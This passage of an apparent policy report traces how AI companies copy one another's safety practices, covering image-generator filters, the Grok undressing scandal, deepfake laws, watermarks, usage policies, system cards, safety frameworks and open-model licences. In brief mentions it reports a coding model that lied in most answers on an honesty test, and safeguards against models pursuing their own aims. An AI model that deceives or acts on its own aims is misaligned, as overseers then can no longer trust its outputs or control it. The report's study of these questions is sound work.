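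OpenAI has meanwhile put more of its protection into filters around the model. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes checks on the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. In a test with prompts written to produce sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules, the system blocked 89.1 per cent of the prompts and returned a harmless picture for 10.4 per cent. It let a forbidden image through in 0.52 per cent of cases, compared with 2.07 per cent for the previous version, though the difference was not statistically significant. These filters appear to work well, but a follower would have to build its own.

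### The Grok scandal

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image generator in August 2024. The generator came from Black Forest Labs, a start-up founded by researchers who had helped create Stable Diffusion. Users of X, the social network where Grok operates, were soon posting fake pictures of politicians. xAI later built its own generators and promoted a "spicy" mode as a selling point.

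In late 2025 and early 2026, people discovered that Grok would digitally undress strangers in photos. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users could turn ordinary photos posted online into sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Unlike specialist undressing sites, X gave the images an immediate audience.

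Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess its risks annually. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

X first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the next two days, and on 14 January X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.

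Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported in October that Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. X had by then changed its age checks on pornography. But the article also described a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said that the subjects had not consented. The European Commission's own investigation was still open in early December.

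xAI did not follow OpenAI's example on safety defaults, even though large companies are expected to copy their rivals' safeguards for fear of scandal. Ignorance and cost are poor explanations, because xAI had one of the best-known brands in the industry and more than three years of other companies' examples to learn from. It was partly selling permissiveness. It later changed its defaults in response to regulators and public outrage.

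That example may still matter in court. Vergnolle notes that plaintiffs suing xAI claim it failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". If a judge accepts that such a standard exists, earlier companies' voluntary choices will help define what a careless company owes its victims. This would be an indirect form of carry-over, as when the senators judged Meta against ChatGPT.

### Laws on sexual deepfakes

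Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Prohibiting such images in the terms of use is not enough, because providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making them (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). For this kind of image, the EU now requires a default that OpenAI chose voluntarily in 2022.

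Other laws deal with the pictures after someone has made them. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images. These duties give a social network a reason to stop its own image generator from producing images it would soon have to delete.

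Enforcement against small operators is much harder. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Their main safeguard was asking users to confirm that the person in the photo had consented.

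Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of an invented woman or man, to avoid violating anyone's privacy. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The test is limited because the ban protects identifiable people, not invented ones. Still, a site that only asks users to tick a box has no obvious way to tell an identifiable person from an invented one. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

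The victims are often women in public life. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That count includes old search results and pages that merely link a politician's portrait to an undressing tool. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Most of this material was on small sites, many of them offshore, where the EU's toughest platform rules don't apply.

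*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that one of the ten sites, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading. That may work better than pursuing each site, since the sites depend on larger companies for advertising, web hosting and customers. But *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

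### Provenance marks

A provenance mark records where a picture came from without restricting what users can make. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. The standard attaches signed information about a file's origin, known as Content Credentials. Anyone with suitable software can read the credentials, but they are easily lost when someone copies or re-saves the file. Google's SynthID instead hides a watermark in the picture. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper by its developers, reports that SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery and acknowledges that any such system has to trade robustness against picture quality.

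Few companies copied DALL·E 2's coloured squares, and OpenAI, the first deployer, later adopted marks that other companies had already designed and used. Adobe attached Content Credentials to Firefly's pictures from its launch in March 2023, and Google introduced its SynthID watermark that August. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials in 2024. It has since adopted SynthID too, as it announced in *Advancing content provenance*, and offers a public tool for checking whether a picture came from OpenAI.

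Marking images has commercial advantages over refusing requests. An invisible watermark doesn't drive users to a competitor, and a shared watermark becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, because a single checker can then recognise more pictures. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

However, membership is a poor measure of use. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 image generators and found machine-readable marks in 19 (38 per cent). Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark. Only nine put a visible label on the picture. The marks were mostly in products whose provider ran the whole system, from the model to the app, rather than products built on someone else's model.

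A mark also has to survive the journey to the viewer. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five large platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. A smaller audit in March 2026, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found some improvement:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
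|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

The generators were partly at fault. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its Meta AI site. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's output, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, so a generator that marks its images consistently can improve labelling on platforms that check for the marks.

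### Video generators

OpenAI became cautious again when it moved to video. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes a 2025 launch by limited invitation, with strict moderation of anything involving children. OpenAI restricted uploads of video and of pictures showing realistic people, although ChatGPT users could already edit photos of people. The company seems to start each new capability with tighter restrictions and loosen them later. In the same year, xAI offered its "spicy" mode for video as well as still images, so the gap between cautious and permissive products reappeared in video.

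Provenance markers were, if anything, less reliable for video than for still images. In a test recorded by the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance marker to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to see this. All eight platforms removed the marker, so even an expert could not have used it to trace the clip.

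### Imitation or law

Since August 2026, the law has also required providers to mark generated images and offer tools for reading the marks. California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that duties for large platforms and device makers will follow in 2027 and 2028. In the EU, providers of older generators had until 2 December to mark their output in a machine-readable form.

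Compliance was uneven at first. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* surveyed 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and xAI, and found that seven did not appear to have a public detector. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every image made by its own company's generator. Some firms had promised to watermark their output only after the new rules began to apply, so the law is the more likely cause in their case.

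Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the companies that acted earlier. OpenAI adopted SynthID itself, which is direct evidence of copying, and it was using Content Credentials two years before the deadlines. But California and the EU had passed their laws in 2024, and a company that expects a legal requirement may prefer to start early. Competitors had also built the standards together, so the practice can't be credited to a single first deployer.

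The evidence that followers imitated the first release is weaker for content limits. Large hosted services blocked nudity before any law on AI images required it, but Google's early caution suggests that concern for their brands would have been enough to make them do so. The block on public figures looks more like OpenAI's own choice, but other companies adopted it unevenly, and OpenAI later weakened it too. The one large company that ignored the common practice of blocking sexual images of real people changed course under pressure from regulators.

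Neither force has done much to improve the available model with the weakest safeguards. Stability AI loosened its strict training-data filter after two weeks, and sites that digitally undress people in photos can now choose from newer open-weight models. Anyone willing to search can still find such a site. The EU's best chance of preventing that is probably to make app stores, hosts and payment companies stop dealing with these sites.

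## Usage policies, system cards and safety frameworks copied between companies

If careful practice passes from the first deployer to its competitors at all, it should be easiest to see in the documents they publish: usage policies for customers, system cards that describe each release, and safety frameworks that set out what the company itself will do. Copying a document takes a rival far less work than copying a filter or a training set, and outsiders can compare two documents directly.

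### How alike the usage policies are

OpenAI set conditions on use when it opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In 2022 it issued a joint statement of best practices with two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs. According to Klyman, the three companies told developers to publish usage guidelines that forbid harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The idea that developers should have a usage policy therefore spread partly through open agreement between rivals.

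Klyman measured how far the usage policies of 30 developers had converged by April 2024. Klyman looked for binding restrictions first in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, then in any separate document that these referred to. Klyman then read every policy line by line and listed each distinct prohibited use, 127 in all, and in a second pass marked which of these each policy contained, counting a match only where the wording was nearly identical.

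Misinformation and harassment are the most common named prohibitions. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children appear in 21 of the 30 policies each, political content in nine and medical advice in eight. All 30 policies also forbid illegal content, so even one that never mentions child abuse images bans them, and the low counts are less alarming than they look. Klyman suggests that more policies name misinformation than child abuse because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or liability. Companies that copy each other's policies for fear of scandal would behave in much the same way.

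Twenty-two policies have a clause protecting the developer from competitors, about as many as the 21 that explicitly mention harm to children. Of the 22, six forbid training other models on the developer's outputs, and the other 16 forbid using the model to build a competing service.

The length of the lists varies enormously. Anthropic's policy had 69 of the 127 prohibitions, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in Abu Dhabi, only six. To compare two policies, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 categories on which they agree, either because both contain the prohibition or because both lack it. On this measure some pairs look almost identical, for three different reasons:

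- BigCode, BigScience and Databricks agree on more than 90 per cent of categories. BigCode and BigScience are research collaborations that use closely related licences, so here someone probably did reuse a text.
- Baidu and DeepSeek agree because both took their bans on subverting state power and harming national unity from Chinese regulatory guidance.
- Together and the Technology Innovation Institute agree mainly on what they leave out. With seven prohibitions and six, they could differ on at most 13 categories, so they would score about 90 per cent even without a single prohibition in common.

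The best-known developers resemble one another much less. Anthropic's agreement with Cohere is below 60 per cent, so they differ on at least 51 categories. Given the lengths of their lists, they can share at most 32 prohibitions, so at least 14 of Cohere's 46 are missing from Anthropic's much longer policy. Some of that difference may be only in wording, since Klyman's method counts the same ban phrased differently as two bans. But the difference does rule out the simplest kind of carry-over, in which a rival copies the leader's policy and changes the company name.

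Much less is known about enforcement. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found that all ten leading developers disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Resale makes enforcement harder because each developer has its own policy. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offers models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and others. Klyman found little evidence that such resellers use their filtering tools to enforce all these policies.

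### The ban on military use

Companies have rewritten their policies since Klyman's count, and the clearest change they share is looser limits on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, also lists Anthropic among the companies that reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

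The sequence is consistent with each company's change making the next one easier, but also with all four wanting the same customer, the American government, which has a very large budget. Both explanations fit the events of early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the department stopped using Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

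OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought OpenAI's agreement left a lot of room for surveillance. Either way, Anthropic's restriction led to a sale for OpenAI. But customers also rewarded Anthropic's refusal, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

Anthropic, one of the nine developers that banned political content in 2024, has also voluntarily relaxed its rule. In August 2025 it narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. A rival that had copied Anthropic's 2024 policy without updating it would now be stricter than Anthropic on political content, as happened with OpenAI's rule on pictures of public figures.

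### From model cards to system cards

The origin of system cards is easier to trace than that of usage policies. They descend from model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to give a model's purpose, its test results and how well the model worked for different groups of people. The paper included two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores online comments for toxicity.

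OpenAI wrote a model card for its language model GPT-2 in 2019. A model card describes only the model, while a product also has filters, usage rules and staff who review complaints. In February 2022 Meta published a "system card" explaining how Instagram ranks posts. Two months later OpenAI released a document on the risks of DALL·E 2, in which it said that both model cards and system cards had inspired the document. This acknowledgement is stronger evidence of copying than resemblance alone, and it shows that OpenAI followed others in how it documented the product, although it was the first to deploy it.

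With GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI turned the system card into a long report on dangerous abilities, including outside testers' findings. Anthropic published "model cards" for Claude 2 and Claude 3, then switched to OpenAI's term in early 2025. Google and Meta kept the older name and usually published less. By early 2025, a major release without such a document was unusual enough to draw complaints, which suggests that a norm existed.

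The norm did not include a deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 that July without a card, despite committing in its safety framework to share test results.

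A more disputed case followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card. Gallagher, who writes for a group that tracks broken safety promises, infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. If so, the public used Gemini 3.1 Pro for a week while Google referred them to Gemini 3 Pro's safety results.

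### What the transparency scores show

Since 2023, a Stanford-led team has measured how much developers disclose about their main models. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies on 100 indicators. Meta's Llama 2 scored highest and Amazon's Titan Text lowest, with 12 points. The average reached 58 in 2024, partly because companies gave the team information they had never published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell to 40.

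That fall exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the team had also rewritten the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the sample. Even so, individual companies' scores fell sharply. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta went from 60 points to 31.

The 13 companies' transparency scores formed three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points, with IBM highest (Stanford University, 2025). This spread suggests that companies do not routinely copy their most open rivals, since copying should bring the scores closer together over time. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, and that industry-wide incentives have little effect.

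Customers seem to influence developers' transparency more than competitors do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that the four developers that sell only to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and earned around five times as many points on questions about training data and computing. A bank's lawyers can demand answers before signing a contract, whereas someone who downloads a free chatbot rarely asks. However, seven of the companies wrote their own reports for the index, while the team had to compile the other six from public material, and companies willing to write a report were probably more open to begin with.

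The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of safety practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Two of their six categories bear on published documents:

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
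| Z.ai | D− | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | D− |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F |

The top three companies have similar grades for information sharing, and all the others are at least a full grade below them. If carry-over is the cause, it has worked best among a few companies that hire from one another and compete for the same customers.

The institute has strong views, and several of the graders share its concern about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, the French developer in last place, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add the controls they need. That complaint is reasonable for some of the grades, but it does little to excuse a poor score for information sharing, since a company that releases its weights can also publish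 its test results.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023. It drew on a concept that METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had introduced earlier that year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic made conditional promises in its framework. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to add stricter safeguards or stop.

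OpenAI published a framework with a similar structure in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. Anthropic's claim that both followed within a few months therefore fits OpenAI better. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. METR's role makes it hard to say how much of the similarity comes from Anthropic. At the least, Anthropic showed that a company could publish such a document and still release competitive models.

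Most of the later adopters had also promised governments that they would publish a framework. Sixteen companies made this pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined afterwards. The deadline was the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published that month. Given this timing, the pledge, rather than Anthropic's example, looks like the immediate cause, although the early frameworks had already made what the governments were asking for familiar.

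Of the 20 companies that publicly promised governments a safety framework by a set date, twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the remaining six, including Mistral and three Chinese developers, as not having published a framework.

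### What the followers left out

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, which they based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, one of which is governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

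| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach, so a score of 34 per cent does not indicate failure. Their "peer ceiling" is more useful for judging carry-over. It is the score a framework would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. The peer ceiling is 54 per cent, and the median company scored 18 per cent. A typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting commitments that its competitors had already published, but it has not done so.

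The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for overseeing its framework. Three companies mention a similar post, and the other eight score zero on this measure. Seven of the twelve also score zero on internal audit. These arrangements need no new science, but they give someone inside the company the standing to object to a launch, which may explain why companies adopt them less often than they list risks.

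The list of risks did spread. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas, nearly always drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most don't explain why they chose these and left out others. A framework adapted from another company's might look like this. Cohere, an exception, explained that it was leaving out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature, but it still came last overall.

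Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its framework. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Their scores for Anthropic predate a major revision of its framework in 2026.

### Whether companies keep to them

xAI copied other companies in setting a safety threshold, but made an exception the first time a model exceeded it. In August 2025 it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for writing code.

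OpenAI, one of the earliest adopters, has had a similar dispute. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require that a model with this rating have safeguards against acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity, but there was no independent body to settle the question before the release.

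OpenAI's framework seems to have had more force later in 2026. In August the company strengthened its safeguards in response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and early signs that a coming model called Astra was exceptionally good at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to computing needs. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model its framework's highest rating for the first time, which brought stricter requirements for release. At the end of that month it proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to write a structured safety argument before continuing any advanced training.

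A cost of 20 per cent is substantial. But OpenAI made these changes in response to its own incident and its own model, so they are not evidence that one company's caution influences another.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote its safety framework on 24 February 2026. The new version divides safeguards into those Anthropic will maintain whatever other companies do and those it recommends to the whole industry. The first group includes its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, which Anthropic had once expected to introduce by itself.

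Anthropic gave several reasons. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

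Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that must stop when a test comes out badly has a motive to choose an easier test. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure, but a rule that creates it would be a poor one for rivals to copy.

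Anthropic's commitments were never as binding as many people thought, because the company had always reserved the right to drop them if other developers did not make similar ones, as Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund trace how that reservation grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency in which a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic now starts from the lower level of safeguards and goes higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The leader's safety also depended on the size of its lead in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues.

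In the revision, Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals and to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It committed to making a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at similar cost, which makes carry-over part of its written policy. Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favourably overall, mainly because they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would probably break.

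### Whether retreat spreads as adoption did

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining frameworks "across the board". Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that others might treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse.

The dates don't support a simple account in which the other companies copied Anthropic's retreat. OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to a competitor's behaviour since April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own. If OpenAI took that idea from Anthropic, the source must have been Anthropic's escape clause of October 2024. The institute does not date the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta, and none of the four companies has publicly cited another's retreat as its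 reason. All four faced the same commercial pressure and lack of regulation, which could have produced similar retreats without any copying.

There is still good reason to expect weakening to spread, because the clauses about competitors automatically release companies from their promises. Suppose companies A and B each promise strict security unless a rival with equally capable models goes without it. Company C, which has promised nothing, then builds such models without strict security. A may now relax its own security, and B may do the same, citing either A or C. Neither A nor B has broken its promise, but C's security has become the standard for all three.

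Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards pushes in the opposite direction, but it applies only where the cost is similar. It therefore doesn't help with expensive safeguards, which companies are most tempted to drop. A framework full of exceptions also gives rivals less reason to expect the company to be careful, and cooperation depends on that expectation in Askell and colleagues' model.

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's new risk reports will spread as its original framework did. Seven months later, OpenAI proposed safety arguments with a similar purpose, but it presented the proposal as a response to a new era of more capable models and modelled it on aviation and nuclear power.

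### How voluntary practice became law

Since these documents became common, legislators have made some of them compulsory. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and to publish a justification for any material change to it. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

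Anthropic counts these laws as a success for its original strategy, and Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for them. This is probably the most important way the early frameworks have carried over, because even a developer that didn't care about Anthropic's opinion in 2023 must now write the kind of document Anthropic introduced.

But the law has mostly copied the form of these policies. It requires a company to have rules and follow them, but lets the company decide how strict they are. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, for example, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law. In Gallagher's account, the document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's legal commitments are vague and its detailed ones remain voluntary. The company could therefore rewrite the detailed commitments two months later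 without changing the legal document.

The penalties are also small. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would bring in enough to pay the maximum fine for one violation in about 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its own rules might hurt it more than the fine.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, thinks the law is right to leave the details open because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts this but would have an independent body write the standards, much as American companies follow accounting rules they did not write. The choice matters for carry-over because a follower that writes its own standard can comply with a weak one. A common standard would either require every company to follow the best existing practice or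 lock in a mediocre one.

Both laws also leave out many followers. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework only if they have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which covers more companies but still excludes small laboratories and people who modify downloaded models at home. The EU also exempts many open-source models from part of its documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk. These limits spare developers who could hardly afford a compliance department, but they also mean that the laws do least about the developers who had the least reason to copy other companies' safety policies.

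A legal duty to produce a safety framework does not always lead to a public one. Mistral signed the EU's code, so it must give the AI Office a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no published version. Klyman also notes that the AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies but not to enforce them.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have adopted usage policies, but most have not adopted safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found no frameworks at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, though it gave all three some credit in its index for other safety pledges, which one reviewer called generic. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai (then called Zhipu), 01.AI and MiniMax did sign, but none of them had published a framework by the time of METR's count.

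The idea has reached China all the same. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a national industry association. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets warning levels and red lines for much the same dangers as the American frameworks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Z.ai also helped to write Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models. But none of China's big commercial developers has yet set out in a document which test result would stop it from releasing its next model.

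Part of the reason may be that these companies answer to a regulator with different requirements. The institute attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation, and its reviewers criticised the companies for leaving safety strategy to the government. Chinese rules specify in detail which content a developer must prevent, so a company that obeys them can be strict about political speech and still have no published plan for a model that helps someone make a weapon. Because the company releases the weights, people can also run the model abroad, where that gap remains and most of the Chinese regulator's powers do not apply.

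## Licences and model cards passed down through open models

A behavioural-use licence, like Stable Diffusion's, requires everyone who shares a model to pass on the licence's list of forbidden uses. If everyone complied, the first developer's prohibitions would reach every later version, including those made by people who had never heard of that developer. Complying also takes little effort, since someone who adapts the model has to do little more than paste in a text.

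### How the restrictions should pass down

BigScience (2022), which built the multilingual language model BLOOM, wrote a general-purpose licence of this kind called Open RAIL-M. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. These clauses do most of the work:

- Paragraph 1 defines derivatives to include distilled models as well as modified versions.
- The same paragraph counts a hosted service as distribution, so a company still has duties if it keeps its altered version on its own servers.
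- Paragraph 4 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to put the use restrictions into the accompanying legal agreement "as an enforceable provision". That person must also hand over a copy of the licence, mark changed files and keep the copyright notices.
- Paragraph 5 forbids the restricted uses and tells each user to require the same of their own users.
- Attachment A lists 13 restricted uses, including breaking the law, exploiting children, harassing people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime.

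Anyone who adapts the model can choose a different licence for the new version, as long as they keep these conditions. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes BLOOM to write fiction and a start-up builds the result into a writing app. The hobbyist must pass the 13 restrictions to the start-up, and the start-up must put them in its terms for customers. But if the hobbyist uploads the model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that allows almost any use, the start-up may never learn about the restrictions.

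*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence's wording, points out that paragraph 4 obliges people to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and doesn't specify who may enforce them. Even a careful hobbyist would therefore not have to act if a start-up's customers used an app built on their model to harass someone.

### From Stable Diffusion to Gemma

Stable Diffusion's licence, dated four days after BigScience's, adapted the same text for image generators but weakened it by dropping two of the 13 restrictions. One had required people to disclose that content was machine-made, and the other had banned impersonating people without their consent, with deepfakes as the example. The ban on harassment remained, but the two dropped restrictions were the ones that applied most directly to fake photographs.

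Large companies wrote their own licences restricting use. Meta's Llama 2 licence of 2023 listed prohibited uses. It also protected Meta's business by barring people from using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and instead required the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama". The naming rule advertises Meta and tells users where a model came from. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires distributors to give recipients a copy of the agreement, and it forbids sexual chatbots, among other uses.

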